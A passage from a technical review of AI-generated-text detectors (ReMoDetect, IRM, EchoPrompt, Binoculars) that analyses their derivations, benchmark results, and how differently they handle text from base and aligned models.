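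The replay buffer supports the idea that the reward model's old knowledge helps detection, because preserving it improved results on a model absent from the training data. But every row of the table starts from the same reward model. Measuring how much the reward model itself contributes would require training a model of the same size that had never learned preferences on the same pairs and mixed texts.

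Changing the reward model made little difference on average. Versions of ReMoDetect that started from the Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B reward models averaged 0.946 and 0.956 over the whole collection, compared with 0.958 for the small OpenAssistant model. Lee and colleagues had suggested that larger reward models might make better detectors, after noticing that the untrained Gemma 7B reward model separated human-written from machine-written stories better than the 2B one. After training, the larger starting models did better on news written by GPT-4 (0.999 and 1.00 against 0.988) but consistently worse on biomedical answers.

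### The same data, a different detector

The most informative experiment compares ReMoDetect with the ChatGPT detector of Guo and colleagues, since both were trained on HC3. The table gives their AUROC as the test data departs from the training data, first in source model and then in domain as well.

| Test texts | ChatGPT detector | ReMoDetect |
|---|---|---|
| HC3 answers by GPT-3.5 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
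| HC3 answers by Claude 3 | 0.967 | 0.999 |
| Stories by Claude 3 | 0.241 | 0.995 |

The ChatGPT detector's performance dropped only slightly when just the source model changed, but it collapsed when the domain changed. The detector had therefore mostly learned to tell people from chatbots in the kind of question answering that HC3 contains.

The ChatGPT detector's AUROC of 0.241 is much worse than guessing, because it gave the human story the more machine-like score in about 76 of every 100 pairs. To do this, it must be responding to a real difference between the two groups, but in the wrong direction. Reversing its scores would raise the AUROC to 0.759, but this wouldn't work in practice because the direction changes from one set of texts to the next. On news by GPT-4 Turbo, the same detector scored 0.044 in the Fast-DetectGPT collection and 0.924 in MGTBench. It also scored in the wrong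 direction on the essays by 2025 models in Adam and colleagues' test.

The comparison is fair with respect to the human-ChatGPT pairs, but the two detectors differ in more than the reward model. ReMoDetect also uses the pairwise loss, the replay buffer and the mixed texts, which contain wording by Llama 3 70B. The experiment shows that HC3's narrowness does not by itself make a detector fail, but it doesn't show which of these changes made ReMoDetect succeed.

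### Short texts, reworded texts and models without a reward model

Short texts give any detector less evidence. When Lee and colleagues cut the texts to between 30 and 210 words, ReMoDetect reached an AUROC of 0.941 on the first 60 words of Claude 3 Opus's texts, while Fast-DetectGPT reached 0.918 only at 210 words. ReMoDetect's result is more impressive if the first sentence or so is the shared opening, as in the printed samples, because then a good part of the 60 words carries no information about the author.

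In the next test, T5-3B, which other researchers had trained to paraphrase, reworded the machine-written texts. The table gives the average AUROC before and after the rewording.

| Source model | ReMoDetect | after rewording | Fast-DetectGPT | after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.987 | 0.914 | 0.961 | 0.872 |
| GPT-4 | 0.979 | 0.872 | 0.906 | 0.745 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.989 | 0.946 | 0.952 | 0.873 |
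| Claude 3 Opus | 0.986 | 0.911 | 0.926 | 0.816 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.985 | 0.883 | 0.968 | 0.879 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.818 | 0.674 | 0.799 | 0.645 |

ReMoDetect still leads in every case, though its lead nearly disappears on Llama 3 70B. Lee and colleagues attribute this robustness to the reward model, arguing that people's preference for a text changes little when some of its words are replaced. They note that the unmodified reward model's AUROC fell by 9.9% on reworded GPT-4 texts, compared with 17.7% for Fast-DetectGPT.

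However, expressing the loss as a percentage of AUROC makes a weak detector's loss look smaller, because chance performance is 0.5 rather than 0. On GPT-4, the unmodified reward model lost 27% of its margin above chance, the full ReMoDetect 22% and Fast-DetectGPT 40%. On Llama 3 70B, Fast-DetectGPT lost the least at 19%, followed by ReMoDetect at 21% and the reward model at 32%. The hypothesis may be right, but these figures support it only for some source models.

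All these texts were machine-written before the rewording. Human text reworded by a model appears only in the training data, as mixed text, and the paper includes no test of how the finished detector classifies it. Ranking mixed text between human and machine text does not determine which side of the threshold it should fall on. Yang and colleagues' results on lightly reworded Chinese texts suggest that ReMoDetect still has difficulty with such text.

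The paper also proposes training language models with ReMoDetect's score so that machine text becomes as varied as human text. It presents this as a benefit, but the detector is public, so anyone who wants to evade it could train against it in the same way.

If high reward is what gives aligned models away, models that never trained against a reward model are an obvious check. Microsoft's Phi-3 models learned their preferences through direct preference optimisation, which trains on the preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Over three Phi-3 models and three domains, ReMoDetect averaged 0.968 and Fast-DetectGPT 0.830. About three-quarters of the difference came from biomedical answers, where Fast-DetectGPT managed only 0.60 to 0.64, and most of the rest came from news. (The paper's own summary row for this test prints 0.953 and 0.912, which are the averages of a different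 table.)

The second check was OLMo 7B-SFT, an open model fine-tuned only on instructions with example answers, with no preference training. ReMoDetect reached 0.971 on its texts, practically the same as Fast-DetectGPT's 0.969. Lee and colleagues explain this by saying that the example answers already reflect what people like. They may be right, but it is at least as likely that the HC3 pairs taught the detector what chatbot answers look like in general, which would explain the result without reference to reward. The reward model's scores on OLMo's texts before detector training would help to decide between the two explanations, but the paper reports only the trained detector's scores.

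### Later tests by other groups

ReMoDetect scored lower in two independent retests. *DetectZoo* (2026), which presents a toolkit for running many detectors under the same conditions, tests it on text from six models, including GPT-4o, Qwen2-7B and Mistral-7B. The detector still did very well on stories, with an average AUROC of 0.980. On paragraphs from SQuAD, a question-answering collection built on Wikipedia, the average was 0.869, ranging from 0.816 for Qwen2-7B to 0.926 for ChatGPT.

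That is well below the 0.958 in the original paper, though the domains and source models differ. It is also far above the older statistics. On another of the toolkit's collections, ReMoDetect averaged 0.868 and log-likelihood averaged 0.484, which is no better than chance. On DetectRL, Liu and colleagues measured an average over AUROC and F1 of 86% for ReMoDetect and 92% for a method that needs no labelled texts and computes a reward from an aligned model and its base model.

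## IRM and EchoPrompt: comparing an aligned model with its base model

ReMoDetect needs labelled human and ChatGPT answers to work well. At NeurIPS 2025, Liu and colleagues presented the *implicit reward model* (IRM), a detector that needs neither labelled texts nor a separate reward model. It computes a reward from two publicly downloadable language models, an aligned model and its base model. The idea comes from the mathematics of direct preference optimisation, which ImBD uses to tune its scoring model.

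### Solving for the reward

When developers align a language model with a reward model, training tries to maximise the following for each prompt x:

Σ_y p(y|x) · r(x, y) − β · Σ_y p(y|x) · log( p(y|x) / q(y|x) )

Here y ranges over all possible answers, p is the model in training, q is the *reference model* it started from, and r is the reward. The first sum is the average reward of the model's answers. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far p has moved from q, and β sets how heavily training penalizes that change.

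This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive as follows:

1. Consider the model p*(y|x) = q(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x). It multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows with the reward. Z(x) is the sum of q(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.
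2. Rearrange the formula to get the reward: r(x, y) = β · log( p*(y|x) / q(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x).
3. Put this expression for r into the training objective. The terms with q cancel, leaving β · log Z(x) − β · Σ_y p(y|x) · log( p(y|x) / p*(y|x) ).
4. Z(x) does not depend on p. The remaining sum is the divergence between p and p*, which is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. The objective is therefore largest when p = p*.

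Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, with rewards 1 and 0. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and β is 1. Then Z is 0.5 × 2.72 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.86, and the trained model gives the answers probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. Someone who has only the two models and Z can recover the rewards with the equation in step 2. The better answer's reward is log(0.73/0.5) + log 1.86 = 0.38 + 0.62 = 1, and the other's is −0.62 + 0.62 = 0.

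Rafailov and colleagues use the equation to train a language model directly on human comparisons. Both answers in a comparison respond to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels and nobody has to compute it. Liu and colleagues instead apply the equation to models that have finished training. They treat the aligned model as p* and the base model as q. Since a detector does not have the prompt, they use an empty one. The term β · log Z is then the same for every text, so they drop it, along with the factor β. What remains is

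IRM(y) = Σᵢ log( p(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) / q(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) )

where yᵢ is the i-th token of the text. A high score points to a machine.

### How far the derivation holds

The proof covers the prompts that developers used in training, which normally do not include the empty prompt. The theory therefore does not determine what probability an aligned model gives to a text when the prompt is empty. Using the same prompt for every text makes the scores comparable, whereas rewards for answers to different prompts are not comparable. But IRM then scores a student's essay as a response to an empty prompt, although a chatbot that wrote it would have been responding to an assignment.

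The two methods also use different reference models. Rafailov and colleagues start from a model already fine-tuned on example answers, which *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) describes as the usual choice. Companies rarely publish that intermediate model, so Liu and colleagues use the base model. They justify this by adding up the rewards of successive training rounds, where the intermediate models cancel because log(p₁/p₀) + log(p₂/p₁) = log(p₂/p₀). However, this works only if β is the same in every round, and fine-tuning on example answers does not maximise a reward.

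The exact solution also requires a model that can represent any set of probabilities, as *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) states. A real model has limited capacity and is trained for a limited time, so it only approximates p*.

The formula still produces a score, because for any two models the log-ratio defines some reward for which the aligned model would be the exact optimum. That reward may not be the one the developers trained on, and it may not match human preferences. It reflects everything that training after the base model changed, including unintended habits.

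The score can also be understood as a likelihood ratio, without any theory of reward. A base model imitates its training text, which people mostly wrote, while an aligned model writes like a chatbot. The log-ratio measures how much more likely the text is under the aligned model than under the base model. A test based on this ratio is the best possible way to decide which of two known sources produced a text. Detection is harder, because machine text usually comes from a third model and base models only roughly imitate human authors.

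### A worked example and the problem of length

Take the sentence "The soup was cold." again, with the same base-model probabilities as before and invented ones for an aligned model:

| Token | The | soup | was | cold | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Aligned model | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Log-ratio | 0 | −0.69 | −0.22 | −0.11 | 0 |

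The IRM score is −1.02. Now take a sentence that a chatbot might write:

| Token | Here | are | some | tips | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Aligned model | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| Log-ratio | 1.10 | 0.22 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 0 |

This sentence scores +3.40. Its perplexity under the base model is 13.3, compared with 7.2 for the soup sentence, so a detector using only that perplexity would rank the two in the wrong order.

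IRM adds up the log-ratios instead of averaging them, so its scores scale with text length. Suppose that machine texts average +0.02 per token, human texts average −0.10, and the best cut-off lies halfway, at −0.04 per token. The threshold should then be −4 for a text of 100 tokens and −16 for a text of 400 tokens. A detector that uses −16 for all texts will wrongly flag average human texts shorter than 160 tokens, such as one of 100 tokens, which scores −10.

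Liu and colleagues found this pattern in real data, where the best threshold changed roughly in proportion to length for texts of up to 360 words. On a later test set with very uneven lengths, they switched to the average log-ratio per token. Binoculars avoids the problem because it divides one average by another, and Hans and colleagues found that the length of news articles had little effect on its classifications.

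### What Binoculars measures in addition

Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT can use the same two models as IRM, but they make a different comparison. IRM compares the probability of the actual token under the aligned model with its probability under the base model. The other two compare it with the aligned model's average log-probability for the tokens that the base model would have chosen. If p is the aligned model and q the base model, Fast-DetectGPT's numerator at each position is the sum of three quantities:

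| Quantity | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| IRM's log-ratio | log p(yᵢ) − log q(yᵢ) | how much alignment raised the probability of this token |
| Typicality under the base model | log q(yᵢ) + entropy of q | whether the token is more probable than the base model's average choice |
| Divergence of p from q | Σᵥ q(v) · log( q(v) / p(v) ) | how much the two models disagree at this position, whatever the token |

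Binoculars uses the same two numbers, so it also mixes these quantities. If one model fills both roles, the log-ratio and the divergence are zero and only the typicality remains. This fits with Hans and colleagues' finding that Binoculars improved as they trained one of its two models further on instructions.

The log-ratio alone handles the capybara problem well, because "capybara" next to "black holes" is improbable under both models and most of the surprise cancels. For a memorised text such as the US Constitution, both models give nearly every token a high probability, so the score should be close to zero. Whether IRM flags the text depends on which side of zero the threshold lies.

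### The retest on DetectRL

Liu and colleagues tested IRM mainly on DetectRL, using Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, and its instruction-trained version. They ran Binoculars with the same pair. The table gives their overall averages and separate averages for AUROC and F1.

| Detector | Overall average | Mean AUROC | Mean F1 | F1 when length varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRM | 91.77% | 0.967 | 89.6% | 82.8% |
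| Binoculars | 87.67% | 0.931 | 85.3% | 81.3% |
| ReMoDetect | 85.86% | 0.913 | 83.4% | 87.2% |
| Log-likelihood | 77.46% | 0.839 | 74.6% | 71.9% |
| OpenAssistant's reward model, unmodified | 68.99% | 0.741 | 66.7% | 76.2% |

IRM's overall average of 91.77% combines four AUROC figures with nine F1 scores, so it is not the share of texts that IRM classified correctly. IRM, Binoculars and ReMoDetect rank in the same order on both measures, so combining them does not affect the ranking. Five of the F1 scores measure how well a threshold chosen on one set of texts works on another. When the threshold was applied to a new domain, source model or type of alteration, IRM's F1 scores were 90% to 91%, compared with 83% to 86% for Binoculars and 78% to 80% for ReMoDetect.

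Text length was the exception. Liu and colleagues set the threshold on texts of 160 to 180 words and applied it to shorter and longer texts, and in a second test did the reverse. ReMoDetect scored 88.5% and 85.9%, ahead of IRM's 82.3% and 83.3%. With a pair of Google's Gemma 2 models, IRM fell to 60.3% and 58.2%. IRM probably fell because it sums its score over tokens, and averaging per token would probably have recovered some of the loss.

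IRM's lead over Binoculars also depends on the benchmark. *Once a Response, Always a Response* retested both with the Llama-3.2-1B pair and found AUROCs of 0.974 for IRM and 0.919 for Binoculars on DetectRL's multi-domain texts. On RAID and on RealDet, a benchmark from 2025, the gap was less than 0.01. With the larger Llama-3-8B pair, IRM led by 0.04 on RAID and 0.02 on RealDet.

DivScore, a benchmark for specialised subjects, includes texts by four models, among them DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues measured average AUROCs on it of 0.985 for ReMoDetect, 0.984 for IRM and 0.971 for Binoculars. IRM therefore looks like a real improvement on the DetectRL benchmark and roughly level with the best alternatives elsewhere.

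IRM's AUROC fell to 0.854 on human texts that a model had polished, which DetectRL labels as human. It was 0.944 on human texts that a paraphrasing tool had reworded and 0.955 on those machine-translated into another language and back. Liu and colleagues explain that polishing raises a text's reward.

### Does reward identify machine text?

The DetectRL results count against Lee and colleagues' argument that aligned models can be detected because they write text with an unusually high reward. If that were right, an unmodified reward model should be a decent detector, and a better reward model should detect more accurately. But OpenAssistant's reward model did worse than plain log-likelihood, and two newer reward models from the GRM family averaged only 49.07% and 38.09%, when random guessing would score about 50%.

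Liu and colleagues also tested Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models with top results on RewardBench, which tests how well a reward model picks the better of two answers. They compared each one with an IRM built from the same language models:

| Language model | Skywork-Reward-V2 | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.43% | 91.08% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.74% | 82.31% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.97% | 60.57% |

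Reward models' skill at predicting what people prefer does not carry over to detection. This may be partly because the prompt is missing and partly because the reward models were trained on machine-written answers, a fact Lee and colleagues had already pointed out.

The evidence therefore supports only a much weaker form of the claim that reward alone identifies machine text. Training on labelled texts raised ReMoDetect's score from 69% to 86%. IRM needs no such training, but the "reward" it computes is the whole difference between an aligned model and its base model, which includes the effects of instruction training. IRM's success supports the view that alignment leaves a detectable mark on text, but it does not show that the mark comes from human preference.

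### EchoPrompt: adding a generic assistant prompt

*Once a Response, Always a Response*, from August 2026, tries to make up for the missing prompt. Its detector, EchoPrompt, places a fixed passage in front of every text. The passage describes the model as a helpful AI assistant and presents the text as content that the model wrote at a user's request, such as an article or an answer to a question. The score is

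EchoPrompt(y) = (1/(n−1)) · Σᵢ [ log p(yᵢ | c, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) − log q(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) ]

where c is the fixed passage, n is the number of tokens and the sum starts at the second token. Apart from the passage, this is IRM averaged over the tokens, so the threshold no longer grows with length.

Only the aligned model gets the passage. With the Llama-3-8B pair on DetectRL's multi-domain texts, this gave an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.968 when both models got the passage.

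The researchers chose the passage by testing candidates on 500 human and 500 ChatGPT answers from HC3, with a pair of Qwen2.5-3B models. Instructions addressed to an AI assistant averaged an AUROC of 0.87, strings of random characters 0.80, and irrelevant text, such as a recipe, 0.77. The paper concludes that meaningful assistant contexts work best, but instructions to respond in an analytical or a neutral style, which are also meaningful, averaged only 0.77 and 0.76, less than the random characters. EchoPrompt needs no training, but the researchers used this small labelled sample to choose its wording.

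The paper attributes this to a trace of the prompt that remains in machine text and that the generic passage reactivates. As evidence, it reports how much the passage alone changes the average log-probability per token in a base model. In Llama-3.2-1B, the passage raised it by 0.026 for machine texts and lowered it by 0.045 for human texts. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the passage raised it by 0.049 for machine texts and 0.021 for human texts.

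These experiments show that the passage helps, but they also fit a simpler explanation. Base models from 2024 were probably trained on a good deal of chatbot output from the web. A passage saying that an AI wrote the following text would make such a model assign higher probability to chatbot-style writing, even if the text carried no trace of its original prompt.

Another experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers removed parts of the passage and measured the gain in AUROC over an empty prompt. With Llama-3.1-8B, the full passage raised AUROC by between 0.05 and 0.06. The sentence describing a helpful assistant raised it by only about 0.015 by itself, while the clause saying that the model generated the text at a user's request raised it by between 0.03 and 0.04.

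### EchoPrompt's results at a strict threshold

With the Llama-3-8B pair, EchoPrompt's average AUROC over five test sets was 0.956, barely above IRM's 0.949. The table shows the share of machine texts each detector caught at a 1% false positive rate (FPR), where the difference is much larger.

| Test set | EchoPrompt | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| DetectRL, by domain | 89.76% | 84.75% |
| DetectRL, by source model | 90.55% | 83.54% |
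| DetectRL, altered texts | 88.90% | 83.88% |
| RealDet | 69.40% | 51.20% |
| RAID | 70.70% | 62.20% |
| Average | 81.86% | 73.11% |

Three of the five sets come from DetectRL, which raises both averages. If each benchmark counted once, the averages would fall to about 77% for EchoPrompt and 66% for IRM, and EchoPrompt's lead would be larger. The thresholds are more reliable than those in the ReMoDetect paper, which had only 150 human texts per domain. The DetectRL sets have about 4,000 to 5,000 human texts each, and the RealDet and RAID sets have 1,000 each.

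The paper gives no detection rates for Binoculars at 1% FPR, so all three methods can be compared only by AUROC. With the Llama-3-8B pair, Binoculars averaged 0.901 on the same five sets. Its weakness was machine text with deliberate typos and similar damage, where it scored 0.888, compared with 0.989 for IRM and 0.992 for EchoPrompt. Both the aligned model and the base model assign a misspelled word low probability, so much of its effect cancels in the log-ratio. IRM did slightly better than EchoPrompt on paraphrased texts, at 0.992 against 0.983.

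The F1 scores in *Once a Response, Always a Response*, the EchoPrompt paper, are not comparable with those of Liu and colleagues. The EchoPrompt paper picks the threshold that gives the best F1 on each test set. Flagging every text in a balanced set gives an F1 of 66.7%, so no detector can score lower when its threshold is picked this way. By contrast, some of the reward models that Liu and colleagues tested had F1 scores below 5%.

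EchoPrompt also detected text from prompts that asked for human-like writing, with AUROCs of 0.970 and 0.996 for two such methods. It distinguished human answers from ChatGPT's in HC3 almost perfectly, although the researchers had chosen the passage using other answers from that collection. It did worse on short texts. Averaged over three Llama pairs, its AUROC was 0.758 on texts of up to 40 words, 0.931 on texts of 81 to 120 words and 0.989 on texts of 321 to 360 words.

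### The effect of the scoring models

IRM and EchoPrompt need a published base model and its aligned version, and results vary enormously with the pair. These are the DetectRL averages that Liu and colleagues measured for IRM:

| Scoring pair | IRM's average |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 91.77% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 91.08% |
| Gemma-2B | 83.72% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 82.79% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 82.57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.31% |
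| Gemma-2-2B | 77.05% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 73.24% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 69.69% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.57% |

The headline result comes from the best of ten model pairs, and larger or newer models do not help. In Alibaba's Qwen family, each generation did worse than the one before. This may be because newer base models were trained on more chatbot text and so already write somewhat like aligned models, which leaves a smaller difference for the log-ratio to measure. Neither paper tests this, and it would not explain why Llama-3.2-1B did better than the slightly older Llama-3.1-8B. With the Gemma-2-2B pair, Binoculars scored 77.81% and narrowly beat IRM.

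The scoring models also explain why two papers report different AUROCs for Fast-DetectGPT on DetectRL's multi-domain texts. Liu and colleagues report 0.680 with the one-billion-parameter Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, while *Once a Response, Always a Response* reports 0.914 with the Llama-3-8B pair and 0.908 with the Llama-3.2-1B pair, so model size doesn't account for the gap. With these small models, the two papers report similar results for the other detectors they ran: 0.794 and 0.797 for log-likelihood, 0.925 and 0.919 for Binoculars, and 0.980 and 0.974 for IRM.

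The two teams set up Fast-DetectGPT differently. Liu and colleagues seem to have used the aligned model both to supply the alternative tokens and to score the text, while EchoPrompt apparently used the base model to supply the tokens. If so, adding the base model raised AUROC by more than 0.2, and a published result for "Fast-DetectGPT" means little unless the paper names both models.

The EchoPrompt paper ran the detectors with seven pairs. The table gives the average AUROC over its five test sets.

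| Scoring pair | Log-likelihood | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars | IRM | EchoPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.754 | 0.708 | 0.699 | 0.714 | 0.768 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.746 | 0.712 | 0.701 | 0.599 | 0.717 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.815 | 0.892 | 0.902 | 0.936 | 0.934 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.809 | 0.888 | 0.898 | 0.927 | 0.931 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.740 | 0.850 | 0.857 | 0.820 | 0.869 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.769 | 0.852 | 0.859 | 0.857 | 0.920 |
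| Llama-3-8B | 0.804 | 0.896 | 0.901 | 0.949 | 0.956 |
| Average | 0.777 | 0.828 | 0.831 | 0.829 | 0.871 |

Averaged over the pairs, IRM is no better than Binoculars. It does better with three of the four Llama pairs but clearly worse with Falcon-7B, the pair that Binoculars uses by default. EchoPrompt is more consistent, and its passage helps most where IRM is weak. But with Qwen2.5-3B, even EchoPrompt does worse than plain log-likelihood, so the passage does not always make up for an unsuitable pair.

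The theory doesn't predict which model pairs will work well, so users have to test several on texts of known authorship, even though the method needs no such texts for training. The best pair on DetectRL's texts, which all come from 2023 models, may not be the best on texts from a newer chatbot.

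## Base and aligned models: which source models detectors catch

IRM measures how much more probable a text is under an aligned model than under its base model, so it should struggle to detect text from a base model, which has had no alignment training. Most of the other detectors share this weakness, though not all of them make the same comparison. Few students or reviewers write with base models, which do not reliably follow instructions, so the weakness matters mostly as evidence of what detectors pick up.

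### One opening, three continuations

Anand and colleagues compared base and aligned models using 100 human texts from each of five domains: college essays, news articles, scientific abstracts, short stories from Reddit and opinion pieces from the blogging site Medium. They cut each text after its first 75 to 100 tokens and kept the rest as the human continuation. A base model and its aligned version then each continued the same opening. The pairs came from the open Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5, Mistral, OLMo 3 and Tulu 3 families.

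Both models in a pair used the same decoding settings. Because longer texts are easier to classify, Anand and colleagues kept a machine continuation only if its length was within 20% of the human continuation's. They also removed base continuations that Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged to be gibberish, so that detectors would not miss a base text merely for that reason.

Pangram flagged 98.5% of the aligned models' continuations and 9.2% of the base models'. GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%, respectively. GPTZero also classified 90.9% of texts correctly when separating aligned from human text, which implies that it flagged roughly 3% of the human texts, about the same rate as for base text.

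Fast-DetectGPT was the only one of the seven detectors that did not flag aligned text more often than base text. Anand and colleagues attribute this to its unreliability, since it had a higher false positive rate on human text. This explanation is not entirely convincing, because Fast-DetectGPT separated aligned from human text with 87.5% accuracy, compared with 81.5% for Binoculars. With equal numbers of both kinds of text, that accuracy means it flagged aligned texts about 75 percentage points more often than human ones. If it flagged base texts at least as often as aligned ones, it must have separated base from human text fairly well too.

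The sampling settings may explain this. Both models chose each token only from the most probable ones that together make up 95% of the probability, whereas people sometimes use words from the remaining 5%. Fast-DetectGPT measures whether an author's tokens are more probable than the alternatives, so it can detect this difference even in text with no chatbot style.

The two models received different prompts. The base model got the whole human opening, preceded in most domains by a short label such as "The following is a short story." The aligned model got a request to write about the topic and to begin with the first 50 tokens of the opening. Anand and colleagues had good reason to do this, since base models handle instructions badly and aligned models tend to start with a chatty preamble. But the base model had up to twice as much human prose to imitate, and it was continuing a text while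 the aligned model was following an instruction. These differences may explain some of the gap between 98.5% and 9.2%. *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (2026), a second study of commercial detectors on unmodified base-model text, also gives particular attention to continuations of human writing.

The experiment provides little evidence about scientific abstracts. The average detector accuracies that Anand and colleagues report are arithmetically consistent only if just one of the eight aligned models contributed abstracts. The other models probably contributed none because most abstracts were too short for the length rule.

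### Overlap with older web text

Anand and colleagues also compared the continuations without using a detector. They indexed about 3.5 terabytes of text, nearly all from before 2023. For each word in a continuation, they found the longest run of words starting there that also occurs in the index, and averaged the lengths of these runs.

| Domain | Human | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
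| Scientific abstracts | 12.2 words | 8.8 words | 6.3 words |
| News | 11.7 | 7.8 | 5.3 |
| College essays | 10.7 | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| Stories | 10.3 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Opinion pieces | 6.1 | 5.1 | 4.8 |

The order is the same in every domain, so base models write more like the older web than aligned models do. The human figures are too high for a fair comparison, because the index includes some of the collections the human texts came from.

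The base figures may have a similar problem. In scientific abstracts, 37.5% of the base models' words were in runs of ten or more words that appear verbatim in the index, compared with 23.7% for the aligned models. Some of these runs are surely stock phrases. Others may be human-written passages that the base models had memorised, and labelling those as human is not much of a mistake.

### Base and chat versions in RAID

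RAID's chat and non-chat versions of MPT, Mistral and Cohere allow a similar comparison. Liu and colleagues sampled 512 pairs of human and machine texts for each of RAID's eleven source models and ran IRM and Binoculars on them with the Llama-3.2-1B pair. The table gives the AUROC for each source model.

| Source model | Chat training | ReMoDetect | IRM | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPT | no | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
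| MPT-chat | yes | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Mistral | no | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Mistral-chat | yes | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Cohere | no | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Cohere-chat | yes | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2 | no | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| GPT-3 | no | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Llama-chat | yes | 0.99 | >0.99 | 0.99 |
| ChatGPT | yes | >0.99 | >0.99 | >0.99 |
| GPT-4 | yes | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

The three detectors perform almost equally on the six chat models, with averages of 0.96 for ReMoDetect, 0.97 for IRM and 0.96 for Binoculars. On the other five models, the averages fall to 0.68 for ReMoDetect, 0.76 for IRM and 0.80 for Binoculars. ReMoDetect scores 0.43 on MPT, which is worse than guessing.

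ReMoDetect's large drop fits Lee and colleagues' argument that alignment raises a text's reward, but the lack of base-model text in the detector's training data could explain the drop equally well.

Binoculars beat IRM on GPT-3, Mistral and Cohere, while IRM did better on GPT-2 and MPT. Binoculars plausibly did better on the first three because its score, unlike IRM's, includes whether the tokens are more probable than the model's average choice. A base model's text can have that property without any trace of alignment. IRM's 0.86 on GPT-2 does not fit this explanation, and Liu and colleagues do not discuss it.

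GPT-3 and Cohere are much easier to detect than the other three models without chat training. These two may not strictly be base models, since both are commercial products and OpenAI sold several instruction-trained models under the GPT-3 name. How RAID generated its texts could also contribute. For example, the penalty on repeated words in some of the MPT texts probably made them score as more human on probability-based detectors. Since the penalty can affect chat models too, it may also explain why MPT-chat is the hardest chat model for ReMoDetect and Binoculars.

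RAID's pairs are therefore less tightly controlled than those of Anand and colleagues, but the results agree, and they extend the finding to detectors that were not trained on labelled texts. Binoculars' AUROC rises from 0.72 on text from the base Mistral model to 0.98 on text from its chat version, so gaps in a company's training data are not the only reason base text is harder to detect.

### What each stage of training adds

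Xu and Zubiaga (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability*, tested Fast-DetectGPT and GPTZero after each stage of alignment, first fine-tuning on example answers and then training on preferences. They used two tasks, both with models based on Llama-7B, Meta's 2023 base model. For question answering, they trained the model themselves on StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites with a lot of programming content. For instruction following, they used models that the AlpacaFarm project had already trained. They tested the detectors on 100 human and 100 machine texts for each version of the model. The table gives the AUROC.

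| Task and detector | Base model | After example answers | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following, Fast-DetectGPT | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Instruction following, GPTZero | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Question answering, Fast-DetectGPT | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Question answering, GPTZero | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

Xu and Zubiaga conclude that preference training tends to make text easier to detect. Only the instruction-following results support this. On question answering, Fast-DetectGPT got worse at each stage of training, and GPTZero did about as well at the end as at the start.

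Length confounds even the instruction-following results. When asked which soil suits a cactus, the base model answered, "Sandy soil is suitable for cactus," while the model with preference training wrote a paragraph on drainage, acidity, watering and sunlight. Across the whole set, answers after the first stage were about three times as long as the base model's, and preference training lengthened them again. Both detectors did better on longer answers, especially GPTZero. Anand and colleagues removed this confound by matching lengths.

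For instruction following, Xu and Zubiaga took the human texts from PubMedQA, a collection of expert answers to biomedical questions, while the models responded to instructions of all kinds. A detector's score could therefore reflect the difference between medical and general writing as well as authorship. The question-answering test avoids this problem because its human answers also come from StackExchange, but its texts mix prose with code. It also has only 100 human and 100 machine texts, so a difference of a few hundredths could be chance.

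This study is therefore only weak evidence about preference training in particular. Its first stage, fine-tuning on example answers, raised the AUROC in three of the four rows on its own. Lee and colleagues likewise found that ReMoDetect caught text from an OLMo model with no preference training almost as well as any other. Much of what makes aligned text detectable may be present before preference training.

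### Hard to detect, or missing from the training data?

Pangram and GPTZero may miss base text because their developers trained them mostly on chatbot output. Pangram's mirror prompts, for example, ask a model for a review or an essay on a given subject, which a base model often cannot write on request. Another possible reason is that base text is close to human text. If the training data were the only reason, adding base text to it would solve the problem.

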